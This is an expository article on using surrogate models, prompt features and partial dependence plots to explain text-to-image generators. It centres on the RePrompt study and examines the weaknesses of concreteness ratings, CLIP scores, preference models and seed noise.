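# Using surrogate models and partial dependence plots to explain which prompt features drive text-to-image output

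## Why explain an image generator through a smaller model

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Small changes in wording can alter the picture a great deal. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive guide to the generator Stable Diffusion and includes a prompt for a cute bunny as an example. Adding the phrase "pixar character" made the bunny more cartoonish and its colours more vivid, while its pose stayed the same. The example shows the effect of one phrase in one prompt. A more general question is which measurable properties of prompts, such as the number of nouns or the concreteness of the words, tend to make the images better or worse for some task.

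One way to explain an image generator is statistical. Researchers collect many prompts and describe each by a few numbers, its prompt features. They generate an image from each prompt, give the image an outcome score, and fit a small proxy model that predicts the score from the features. The proxy is quick enough to query as often as they like, so they study it and offer their findings as an explanation of the generator. The main difficulty with the method is whether findings about the proxy justify conclusions about the generator.

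### From text to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of model that makes pictures by removing noise. In Lee and colleagues' explanation for non-experts, the model first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text encoder converts them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The encoder comes from CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images to place a text and a fitting image near each other in a shared space. Image generation then starts from random noise. A neural network repeatedly estimates the noise in the current array of numbers and subtracts part of it, while the text vectors steer each step towards the prompt. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly they steer. Finally, the model scales the result up into a full-size picture.

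Generating an image takes time. According to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), early diffusion models needed a thousand or more denoising steps for one image, and each step took a lot of computation because the models worked directly on pixels. Later models work on a compressed version of the image, with each side shrunk by a factor such as 4 or 8. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an extra stage in which one network predicts the CLIP vector of a matching image from the caption. A diffusion network then generates the image from that vector. Autoregressive generators instead build the image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before.

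The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise is random, and some pictures are better than others. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) took 50 prompts, generated 20 images from each on several diffusion models, and scored every image with PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. The average score differed greatly from prompt to prompt. The noise determined how far each image scored above or below its prompt's average, and noise that worked well for one prompt was barely more likely to work well for another. This helps anyone trying to explain scores by prompts, because each prompt has a stable average score to explain, although a single image gives only a rough estimate of it.

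### Explaining a model from the outside

A model-agnostic explanation treats the model as a black-box function and relies only on its inputs and outputs. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues for this approach because it leaves people free to choose the model, the kind of explanation and the terms the explanation uses. The choice of terms matters a good deal for image generators, which work internally on vectors that mean nothing to a reader. A model-agnostic explanation can instead use features that almost everyone understands, such as "number of nouns".

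Explanations also differ in scope, and a local explanation covers a single prompt. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes one for models that edit a picture based on written instructions. The method creates variants of the instruction with some words left out and measures how much the output changes. It then fits a linear model that predicts the size of the change from which words are present, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and each word's coefficient is its share of the influence.

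A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many prompts. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) list partial dependence plots and interpretable surrogate models among the standard tools for this. According to O'Reilly's *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, global interpretations can be approximate or based on averages. If extra adjectives helped sad prompts and hurt cheerful ones by the same amount, the global curve for adjectives would be flat, and a reader would wrongly conclude that adjectives do nothing. A local explanation could find the effect in each prompt but would give no guidance on how to write the next one, so finding general rules for prompts requires a global explanation, despite the averaging.

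### Stand-ins for slow simulations

Proxy models are much older than image generators. Physicists and engineers built them because their simulations were slow, and called them surrogates, emulators or meta-models. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, begins with the response surface methods of industrial statistics. In these methods, an experimenter fits a simple polynomial to a few trial runs of a process and uses it to look for better settings, such as the time and temperature of a chemical reaction.

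The chapter's example from computing is a formula for the weight of a light aircraft's wing, with nine inputs. Plotting the weight against two of the inputs on a 100-by-100 grid takes 10,000 evaluations, so plotting all 36 pairs takes 360,000. If each evaluation were a one-second simulation, this would take 100 hours and cover only pairs of inputs. The solution is to run the simulation at a small number of well-chosen inputs, fit a statistical model to the results, and use that model for everything else.

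The word "surrogate" has since gained a second meaning. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish the engineering surrogate, a fast emulator that may be as opaque as the simulation it emulates, from the simplified, readable proxy used in explainable AI. The predictor in *Naïve PAINE* is an engineering surrogate. It estimates an image's preference score from the prompt and the starting noise in under two milliseconds, without generating the image. With the noise left out, its ranking of prompts correlated at about 0.7 with their ranking by true average score. But its input is the text encoder's vectors, so a user can learn that a prompt will probably do badly but not which property of the prompt is responsible. A proxy for explaining prompts has to be fast and also use features that people can read.

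### RePrompt and the case for a proxy

Wang, Shen and Lim (2023), in *RePrompt*, set out this approach for image prompts to make generated images express emotions. An image generated from a sentence about a promotion or a lonely evening may show the people and the place but miss the mood. In interviews, 19 participants tried to fix such prompts by hand, at first by trial and error. For a more systematic method, Wang and colleagues described 10,000 emotional texts by 20 word-level features, generated one image from each text, and scored how well the image matched the text's emotion. They then trained a proxy model on the results, which predicted the match only modestly better than guessing. They used it to find which feature values went with high scores and turned those values into editing rules. They tested the rules with computed scores and with 197 human raters.

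Researchers have since used the same approach outside image generation. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of language models that grade student answers, fitted a proxy to 33 features of the task, the language model and the prompt to predict how much agreement a grading set-up would reach. It then explained the proxy with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features.

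Wang and colleagues explain a smaller proxy model instead of the generator itself because explanation methods call the model many times, which they judged "unscalable" for generative AI. A partial dependence plot, for example, is a curve of a model's average prediction as one feature takes each of its values in turn and the others stay as they are. A curve with 20 points, each averaged over 10,000 prompts, needs 200,000 evaluations. DALL-E 2 took about ten seconds per request, so one curve would take 23 days, and curves for 20 features would take 463 days. DALL-E 2 also had no programming interface at the time, and the team was entering prompts on a website by hand. With a proxy, the generator only has to produce the 10,000 training images. The small model can then make the 4 million predictions for all 20 curves in a few minutes.

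Computing time is a weaker reason to use a smaller model than those figures suggest, though. An average can be estimated with far fewer than 10,000 prompts. With 500, the random error grows by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), and all twenty curves take 23 days. Generators have also become faster. Shirvani describes distillation, which trains a copy of a diffusion model to do in a few steps what the original does in many. One such method made generation 100 times faster, which would cut even the 463 days to under five.

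The second problem, which a faster generator would not solve, is that a generator accepts text and not feature values. The prompt "a sad woman by a window" has two nouns. If the next point on the curve requires five, someone has to choose the other three. "Rain", "letter" and "suitcase" would probably deepen the sadness, while "balloons", "cake" and "confetti" would probably ruin it. Both versions have five nouns, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other as the five-noun version of the original prompt. The new words also change the nouns' average concreteness, which was supposed to stay fixed.

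A proxy takes numbers, so setting the noun count to five is trivial. There is a catch. The proxy's training data hold no version of the woman at the window with three extra nouns. They hold other prompts, about other things, that happen to contain five. What the proxy estimates is an average over those:

*g*(*x*) ≈ E[ *y* | features = *x* ]

Here *g* is the proxy, *x* is a set of feature values, *y* is the outcome score, and E is the average over prompts with those feature values and over the starting noise. If prompts with many nouns tend to describe different events from prompts with few, the curve for nouns also reflects the difference in events. The proxy makes it easy to estimate what happens when a feature changes, but the estimate comes from comparing prompts that may also differ in other ways.

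### The chain from prompt to edit

Put together, the method has six steps. RePrompt went through all of them, and something drops out at each.

1. The prompt becomes a row of feature values. Word order and most of the meaning disappear. "A dog chases a child" and "a child chases a dog" have the same parts of speech and the same concreteness, so the proxy cannot tell them apart.
2. The generator makes an image from the full text of the prompt. For its training images RePrompt used VQGAN-CLIP, an open-source generator that adjusts a picture over many rounds (RePrompt allowed 300) to bring it closer to the prompt, as measured by CLIP. With a single image per prompt, a poor prompt and an unlucky start look the same.
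3. A scoring model reduces the image to one number. Very different pictures can get the same score, and any blind spot in the scoring model passes into everything that follows.
4. The proxy learns to predict the score from the features. Palar and colleagues point out that a surrogate adds a layer of uncertainty of its own, and that trends read off a flawed one give a false picture of the underlying relationships. RePrompt gave up some detail here as well, since its proxy predicted only whether a score lay above the mean.
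5. A method of explanation condenses the proxy into a ranking of features or a set of curves. The individual prompts vanish into the averages.
6. The researchers turn the explanation into a rule and apply it to new text. A curve can recommend more adjectives, but it cannot pick them, and RePrompt had to draw candidates from ConceptNet, a database of related words. The edited prompts then went to DALL-E 2, although the proxy had learned from VQGAN-CLIP's images, so this step also crosses from one generator to another.

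A larger budget could fix some of these problems. Generating several images per prompt would average out much of the starting noise in the second step. More prompts would probably have helped RePrompt less, because Wang and colleagues found that training levelled off after about 8,000 texts. Later steps can't restore what the first step discards, so they all depend on the choice of features.

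## Choosing the prompt features

A proxy model can attribute differences in score only to the features it receives. If something else about a prompt affects the score but is unrelated to those features, its effect looks like noise. If it tends to occur with one of the features, the proxy attributes the effect to that feature. Suppose some prompts name the emotion, as in "I feel lonely". An image generated from a prompt containing "lonely" will probably match "lonely" better, and "lonely" is an adjective. If the proxy receives the number of adjectives but not whether one of them names the emotion, the results may suggest that adjectives help in general.

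### From interviews to twenty features

Wang and colleagues got their ideas for features from the edits people made to prompts and their reasons for making them. They interviewed 19 university students, who each worked through ten short texts about everyday emotional situations. For each text, the participant rated how well four DALL-E 2 images matched the text and its emotion. The participant then rewrote the text to get a more expressive picture while trying to keep the situation, and explained the changes aloud. The researchers didn't use the ratings to evaluate the images, since people tend to overvalue things they helped make.

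The table lists the five main strategies, each with one participant's edit and its effect on simple word-level features.

| Strategy | Example | Effect on word-level features |
|---|---|---|
| Add or adjust emotion words | Added "I feel lonely" to a text about missing a roommate | One more verb and one more adjective |
| Add context that conveys the emotion | "go home alone the other day" became "walk home alone at quiet and dark night" | More adjectives, and more concrete ones |
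| Simplify | Two sentences about a boss who yelled became "I am angry at my boss" | Fewer verbs and pronouns |
| Make the text more concrete | A wish for "privacy" became "my own room" | A concrete noun in place of an abstract one |
| Describe a picture instead of speaking in the first person | "I was all alone the other day when my kids left" became "devastated man alone in room" | No pronouns and no verbs |

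Wang and colleagues reduced these strategies to two principles: state the emotion and the key ideas concisely, and make the description concrete. For each part of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on), they counted the words in the text to measure conciseness and averaged the words' concreteness ratings, which gave 20 features in all.

The participants' strategies partly conflict, since some people added context and others cut it, and each person judged from a handful of attempts. A proxy fitted to 10,000 texts can show which tendency holds more widely. It can't test the first strategy in the table, because none of the 20 features measures whether a word names an emotion. RePrompt still adds the emotion's name to every prompt it edits, so the proxy provides no evidence for that part of the edit. Wang and colleagues mention that a lexicon of emotional words could be added to the features.

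### One prompt as a row of numbers

The concreteness scores come from *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman. They asked more than 4,000 people to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). You can explain a concrete word like "couch" by pointing at a couch, but you need other words to explain an abstract one like "justice". The list has 37,058 single words, in dictionary form, and 2,896 two-word expressions.

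Take the prompt "A wet acrobat drops an orange accordion". The online dataset *concreteness ratings*, a copy of the list, has 4.46 for "wet" and 4.66 for "orange". The nouns "acrobat" and "accordion" have 4.46 and 4.86, and "drop" has 4.21. Six of the prompt's features are then:

- nouns: 2, with a mean concreteness of (4.46 + 4.86) / 2 = 4.66
- adjectives: 2, with a mean concreteness of (4.46 + 4.66) / 2 = 4.56
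- verbs: 1, with a mean concreteness of 4.21

If "loving" (1.73) replaces "wet", the adjectives' mean falls to about 3.2. Two adjectives that each score about 3.2 would have the same mean, although a generator might treat them quite differently from "loving, orange".

The raters saw each word by itself, so some may have thought of the fruit when they rated "orange". Reijnierse, Burgers and colleagues warn in *How polysemy affects concreteness ratings* that ratings collected this way can mix up a word's different senses. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) asks a language model how concrete a word is in its sentence, which could separate the colour from the fruit.

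The ratings also mostly followed sight and touch, although Brysbaert and colleagues told people to consider all the senses. "Noisy" got only 1.69 and "deafening" 1.41, even though both describe things people can hear. This bias is probably an advantage for work on images, because it favours what people can see.

The list leaves out proper names. In the interviews, DALL-E 2 failed on "Nintendo switch", and one participant guessed that the model had no data about the console. The word-level features can't capture this problem because "Nintendo" has no rating and "switch" gets the rating of an ordinary switch.

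A prompt without adjectives has no mean adjective concreteness, because the mean would be zero divided by zero. Everyday writing often has no adjectives; "I miss her" has no adjectives or nouns. The concreteness scale starts at 1, so entering 0 would place the prompt below the most abstract word, and the low end of a curve would describe prompts with no adjectives instead of prompts with abstract ones. Entering the average makes the prompt look like one with ordinary adjectives. LightGBM, the method behind RePrompt's proxy, builds many small decision trees and can accept a blank. But a partial dependence plot replaces the blank with each value it tests, such as 4, so its average includes prompts with no adjectives as if they had adjectives of that concreteness. Wang and colleagues do not report which option they chose.

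### Readable, adjustable and predictive

RePrompt's features had to be intuitive for lay people and easy to change by adding, deleting or replacing words. They also had to predict the score, because otherwise they could not help explain it. It is hard to find features that meet all three requirements.

Wang and colleagues left out parse trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a sentence, because lay people have no training in reading them. Evidence from language models suggests that this may have reduced accuracy somewhat. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) uses a classifier with 55 linguistic features to distinguish, among 10,000 prompts, the quarter that got the best answers from the quarter that got the worst. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good prompt above a random bad one, was 0.80 with all 55 features and 0.77 with only the 27 that measure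 grammatical dependencies, such as the link between a verb and its object. Guessing would score 0.5. But one of the features associated with worse answers was the rate of "dep", a parser's label for links it can't classify, and users are unlikely to know what to do with that. These figures also concern text answers graded by GPT-4, and the best and worst quarters are easier to tell apart than prompts in general.

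Readable features can be hard to adjust, too. "Room" is clearly more concrete than "privacy", but swapping one for the other changes what the sentence is about. RePrompt based its editing rules on six of the 20 features, the counts and mean concreteness of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which Wang and colleagues picked because they were important to the proxy and easy to adjust. Even so, the rules change only the number of nouns and verbs, not their concreteness, to avoid changing the prompt's meaning.

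### Other ways to describe a prompt

The simplest alternative is a column for each keyword, with a 1 if the prompt contains it and a 0 if not. According to Wang and colleagues, Liu and Chilton combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and found that "a painting of love in the abstract style" worked no better or worse than "love abstract art". This supports using keyword columns for short prompts, because a list of keywords loses little if the phrasing makes no difference. The columns suit experiments in which the researcher controls the vocabulary, but in 10,000 everyday sentences, most words occur too rarely to estimate their effects.

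Style modifiers need fewer columns. Oppenlaender studied online communities of AI artists and sorted the terms in their prompts into five types: subject terms, style modifiers, quality boosters, repetitions and "magic terms". Users can easily add a style modifier without changing the prompt's content. But a column for style modifiers would have been useless in RePrompt's training data. It would be almost all zeros, because people don't add phrases like "highly detailed, oil on canvas" when they tell a friend about a promotion.

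Sentence embeddings, the vectors that a language model or text encoder computes from a whole prompt, are much better at prediction. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.43 between the similarity of prompts, measured by their CLIP vectors, and the similarity of the resulting images. For *PQPP* (2024), Poesina, Costache and colleagues collected human judgements of images from 10,200 prompts. The number of words in a prompt correlated at only about −0.1 with how relevant people found its images. Predictions from BERT, a language model trained further on these judgements, correlated at 0.57 for the generator GLIDE and 0.28 for Stable Diffusion XL. Later work has used learned predictors to pick good starting noise before generation. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026), this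 improved images, though how much depended on the predictor and on the model that scored the results. But embeddings, like the predictor in *Naïve PAINE*, don't show a user what to change.

The most promising compromise is to have a language model label the prompts. In *Expertise elevates AI usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) asked 50 professional artists and 49 lay people to write prompts that would either copy a reference image or depart from it as far as possible. GPT-4o then labelled 787 prompts by whether they mentioned a style, a genre, a medium, a colour, descriptive adjectives, subjects or a setting. A linear regression, one of the simplest surrogates, predicted success from these labels and the prompt's length. Naming a style and describing the setting helped. Describing the subject was riskier, because a wrong description moves the image away from the target.

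"Name a style" is advice that anyone can follow, and it couldn't have come from a word count. However, the labels come from another opaque model, and Eisenmann and colleagues checked only a selection of them. Artists were also more likely than lay people to name a style, and their images were better on average. Some of the apparent benefit of naming a style may therefore come from being an artist, a problem that better labels wouldn't solve.

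### Order, phrases and relations

The proxy can't distinguish a dog chasing a child from a child chasing a dog, but the generator has the information to do so. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaces the usual text vectors with ones that encode only each word's meaning and position. Diffusion-transformer generators still produced images about as good and as faithful to the text as before, so the image model itself must infer how the words relate.

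Embeddings may not solve the proxy's problem with word order. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance on Winoground, a test of matching two images to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A proxy that used CLIP vectors as features might still have trouble distinguishing "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog".

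Phrases cause a related problem. RePrompt's edited prompts are lists of single words separated by commas, so "old friends" became "old, friends", and DALL-E 2 produced pictures of many elderly people. No model using these features could have predicted the difference, because both versions have one adjective and one noun with the same ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest adding n-grams (sequences of neighbouring words) or grammatical dependencies, though this would make the features harder to understand. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) studies the same issue inside the generator's text encoder, treating an expression that conveys a single concept as one item, and finds that simple changes at this stage can substantially improve how well the image matches the prompt.

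Word counts can also be a poor measure of how much a generator has to draw. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026), in *Imag-Eval*, propose a different count, the compositional load of a prompt *p*:

CL(*p*) = *I* + *E* + *T* + *C* + *Si* + *Sp*

*I* is the number of objects, counting each copy. *E* and *T* are the numbers of required emotions and pieces of text. *C*, *Si* and *Sp* count the requirements on colour, size and position, once for every object they apply to. "A blue apple under a table" has two objects, one colour requirement and one position requirement, for a load of 4. "Three blue apples under a table" also has two nouns and one adjective, but it has four objects, three colour requirements and three position requirements, for a load of 10. In tests on 1,140 prompts and over 2,000 more from another benchmark, difficulty depended mainly on this load, not on prompt length.

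Current generators show the same pattern when the wording changes but the content doesn't. *LogicVal* (2026) tests them on prompts that give a number of objects and a logical rule the objects must satisfy. Spelling out the rule in more detail raised GPT-Image-2's success rate only from 0.58 to 0.61 and made almost no difference to the other models. Ignoring mistakes in the number of objects raised GPT-Image-2's rate from 0.58 to 0.83. Eisenmann and colleagues found that longer prompts worked slightly better, but the extra words may have added information about the target picture. So if a proxy shows an effect of word count, the likely cause is what the additional words describe.

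Compositional load would be a better feature than word count for prompts that list objects, but it would be less useful for RePrompt's texts. "I miss her", for example, specifies no colours, sizes or positions, so the generator has to supply nearly everything that would make the picture sad.

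## Scoring the generated images

The proxy learns from scores and never receives an image, so it learns the scoring model's errors too. Suppose each score has three parts:

*y* = *h* + *b* + *e*

Here *h* is the average rating people would give to images from the prompt, *b* is the scoring model's systematic error on that prompt, and *e* is random variation from the starting noise. The random part averages out to zero, so for prompts with feature values *x* the proxy estimates

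E[ *y* | *x* ] = E[ *h* | *x* ] + E[ *b* | *x* ]

If the error *b* is the same for every prompt, it moves a curve up or down without changing its shape. But if the scoring model scores actions too low, for example, the curve for the number of verbs will slope downwards even where people see no difference. The model's average error is therefore not enough to tell whether the curves have the right shape.

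### The CLIP score

RePrompt used the CLIP score, which is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector *c* for a text and its vector *v* for an image:

CLIP score(*c*, *v*) = cos(*c*, *v*) = (*c* · *v*) / (‖*c*‖ ‖*v*‖)

In theory it runs from −1 to 1. In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, generated images score between 0.18 and 0.34.

The score measures two kinds of alignment. For image-emotion alignment, the text is only the name of the emotion, such as "sad". For image-text alignment, it is the whole prompt, such as "My best friend will be going to school in another country for 4 years." For that prompt, a cheerful picture of a school could score well on image-text alignment but badly on image-emotion alignment. The editing rules came from the proxy for image-emotion alignment.

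There was some reason to trust CLIP to recognize emotions in images. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which presumably include many emotional words. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Bondielli and Passaro in which CLIP sorted images into eight emotions with an accuracy of 0.49 without any training for the task, compared with 0.48 for a network trained for it.

CLIP produces a vector for any input, including nonsense. Wang and colleagues found that the string "#%@)%I" scored higher with the word "dog" (0.8869) than "animal" did (0.8832). These scores are so high because they compare text with text. An image generated for a text about a happy parent also scored higher with "!@#$%" (0.1826) than with "joyful" (0.1795).

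RePrompt's texts contained no such strings, so this did no direct harm. But it means a score of 0.18 isn't evidence that an image is at all joyful. CLIP scores are only useful for comparisons, and the safest comparison is between two images for the same text, but a proxy has to compare images for different texts. If images in general score higher with "lonely" than with "joyful", texts about loneliness will more often score above the mean, whatever their images look like. And if people use fewer nouns when they write about loneliness, the proxy will attribute those higher scores to the low noun count. Subtracting each emotion's average score before fitting would prevent this, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

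### How far CLIP agrees with people

Wang and colleagues checked the score against Emotion6, a set of 1,980 images that people had labelled with probabilities for six emotions. For each emotion, they correlated the images' CLIP scores with the human labels:

| Emotion | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.61 |
| Fear | 0.42 |
| Disgust | 0.35 |
| Anger | 0.24 |
| Joy | 0.08 |
| Surprise | −0.16 |

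The two measures share 37% of their variation for sadness and under 1% for joy (the squared correlations). Images that people found more surprising tended to get slightly lower surprise scores. RePrompt's training texts covered 32 emotions, pleasant and unpleasant, and the proxy treated all their scores as equally reliable. The proxy's curves are probably reasonable evidence about sad pictures and very poor evidence about joyful ones. Emotion6 dates from 2015, so the check also doesn't cover how CLIP scores the odd-looking output of VQGAN-CLIP, which was steered by another version of CLIP.

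CLIP also has trouble with literal content. According to *GenAI-Bench* (2024), CLIP handles word order poorly, which limits the CLIP score. CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens. *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) attributes a slightly lower CLIP score on long prompts to this limit, and adds that the score is insensitive to whether lettering in the image is correct. The limit hardly matters for RePrompt's short texts, but a proxy model for long prompts could show an effect of word count that is due entirely to the limit. In *TIT-Score* (2025), which tests scoring methods on long prompts, people ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image second among the generators, while the CLIP score ranked it ninth.

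Researchers have largely moved on from the CLIP score. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) drops it as an older, indirect measure of what people like. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) still reports it alongside newer scores, but warns that it may miss errors in fine detail.

### Asking a model questions about the image

One replacement uses a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), gives the model the generated image and the question "Does this figure show [prompt]?" The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes".

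An older method, TIFA, has a language model break the prompt into questions and counts the share that the vision-language model answers as expected. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in Soft-TIFA. They ask one question for each object, attribute, number and relation in the prompt, and average the probabilities of the right answers. "A blue sheep playing with three pigs" has five such elements. Suppose the vision-language model gives the number of pigs a probability of 0.1 and the other four elements 0.95 each. The ordinary average is 0.78, which roughly describes how much of the prompt the image matches. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is 0.61, because one clear failure lowers it more. It therefore suits judging whether the whole image is correct.

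Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean had an AUC of 0.945 against human judgements. Using the same vision-language model, VQAScore reached 0.924 and TIFA 0.916. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests current generators with pass/fail questions, and its automatic answers matched the majority answer of three people on 348 of 365 questions, or 95.3%. Agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when it first had to ground its answer in evidence, measured on 117 questions that needed this step.

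These scores have their own biases. Kamath and colleagues found that the vision-language models were stricter than people about verbs, so a proxy fitted to such scores would overstate how much verbs hurt. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) object in *DynEval* that most question-based scores check whether the right things are present but overlook distortions and other faults in the picture. They propose a small model that writes and answers questions about both. Across 11 benchmarks, it agreed with people better overall than existing methods did.

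Scoring models can also become less accurate as newer image generators come out. The original GenEval, from 2023, used an object detector and CLIP. According to Kamath and colleagues, its results were within about 3 percentage points of human judgements for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it marked 75.4% of the images correct, while people marked 93.1% correct. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it could miss a correct table shown differently. VQAScore also agreed less with people on generators that came out after its vision-language model, though Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less. If an old scoring model is used to explain a new generator, the explanation may show which prompts cause scoring errors rather than which prompts the generator handles badly.

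A researcher could also ask a vision-language model "Does this image express loneliness?", but GenEval 2's good results concern objects, colours, numbers and positions. Researchers would need a check like the one on Emotion6 to know whether those results extend to moods. Asking a yes/no question is probably safer than asking for a mark out of ten, since *MJ-Bench* finds that vision-language models give more accurate and stable feedback in words than on numerical scales.

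### Learning what people prefer

A preference model learns from human choices between images. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), PickScore's training data came from users of a web app who picked their favourite among the images for their own prompts. For ImageReward, annotators rated and ranked several images per prompt. For HPSv2, annotators ranked images by quality first and fit with the text second, which makes it an odd choice for measuring alignment.

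*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) provides the best comparison of all these methods. It uses 1,000 pairs of images, with both images in each pair made from the same prompt, and measures how often each scoring method favours the image that people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Scoring method | How it works | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity of text and image | 51.0% |
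| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% |
| VQAScore | Probability of "yes" | 58.3% |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General model, asked to compare | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | General model, asked to compare | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model, asked to compare | 74.4% |

These figures are much worse than the ones from *GenEval 2*, but the pairs were chosen to be hard. Hu and colleagues removed every pair on which nine vision-language models nearly all agreed and kept only pairs with a clear human preference. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* criticizes the opposite practice, in which the inventors of a score test it on images that are easy to tell apart. Typical training data for a proxy would fall between the two in difficulty.

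Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs of images from two different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. The lower figure is more relevant here because all the images used to fit a proxy come from one generator. Taking a majority vote over nine answers raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one percentage point, so most of their errors aren't random and won't average out.

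Another problem with preference models is that people usually prefer attractive pictures, but some prompts ask for unattractive ones. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 300 image captions to request things like poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. It generated one image from each original caption and one from each rewrite, then tested whether scoring models gave the higher score to the image that better fitted the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 did so in only 38% of cases, worse than guessing. PickScore managed 85%, plain CLIP 91%, and BLIP, another older image-text matching model, 97%, so the difficulty of the prompts does little to explain HPSv3's result.

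Guo and colleagues also generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. Given a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher than the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The older BLIP model did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. If RePrompt had used HPSv3, any feature that made pictures more cheerful might have looked helpful, even for texts about loneliness. The CLIP score, by contrast, tracks sadness fairly well but joy hardly at all.

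Part of the explanation may be whose preferences the model learned. Guo and colleagues point out that 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and that it was trained only on pairs on which annotators agreed very strongly. This filtering leaves out the images people disagree about.

Abdel Magid and colleagues found demographic biases in scoring models by having them score sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last among the racial groups. VQAScore favoured images of White people for positive descriptions and images of Black people for negative ones. When the prompts named occupations, scores also followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The effect that a surrogate model estimates for the keyword "nurse" could therefore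 reflect who appears in the picture rather than how well the generator drew a nurse.

### Asking people

Human ratings avoid the need for a scoring model, and they may cost less than expected. In RePrompt's user study, each rater earned $5 for rating 60 images on both kinds of alignment, or about 8 cents per image. At that rate, rating each of the 10,000 training images once would have cost about $830, and rating each one 20 times would have cost about $16,700.

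One rating per image would have been noisy, because the correlation between a single rater and the group averaged only 0.39 for image-emotion alignment. Agreement depends a lot on the question. When Kamath and colleagues asked three people whether an image matched a simple prompt about objects and colours, all three gave the same answer 85% of the time. On the culturally specific prompts of *CulturalFrames* (2025), agreement between people was 0.38. Every automatic score did worse, and the CLIP score did so consistently.

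Raters also let one judgement influence another. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the ratings for emotion and for text, and suspected that raters partly copied their first answer, since the text ratings came second and took less time. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) may show the same effect among professional annotators, who rated 18 generators from 1 to 10 on five aspects, including aesthetics and alignment. The generators' overall averages ranged from 2.4 to 9.1, but each generator's five scores mostly lay within 0.7 points of each other. Perhaps good generators are good at everything, but if raters give an image a higher alignment score because it is attractive, a proxy will have trouble separating alignment from aesthetics.

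### One prompt, many images

RePrompt uses a single image per training text, so each score would depend partly on the random starting noise even if the scoring method were perfect. Wang and colleagues print three DALL-E 2 images for each of four texts. For the text about the happy parent, the image-emotion scores are 0.18, 0.19 and 0.25, while the averages for the four texts only range from 0.20 to 0.23. These images are illustrations, not a random sample, so they may exaggerate the variation, but it is clearly not negligible.

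The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021), Liu and Chilton noticed that different seeds gave slightly different compositions with VQGAN-CLIP, the model RePrompt later used. They generated 1,296 images from 144 prompts and nine seeds to find out whether users should try several seeds before changing their keywords. They expected no seed to stand out. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) studies how seeds affect quality, human preference, style and composition in diffusion models.

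Some seeds seem to work better than others for certain prompts. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 512 images from prompts that asked for four objects in a setting. Objects tended to appear in different areas depending on the seed. With seed 23 they were often tiny or missing, while seed 50 was generally more reliable. This does not necessarily contradict the finding in *Naïve PAINE* that noise which suits one prompt is barely more likely to suit another, because all the prompts here needed room for four objects, so a layout that suited one would suit the rest. Using a single seed for every training prompt is a bad way to control the noise, because that seed's peculiar layout could be mistaken for a general property of the generator. It is better to use several seeds, and the same ones for every prompt.

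Scores averaged over many prompts are much steadier than the scores of individual prompts, which can be very noisy. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports minimal differences between five seeds on a benchmark of over a thousand prompts. This is expected, because averaging 1,000 independent errors shrinks them by a factor of about 32.

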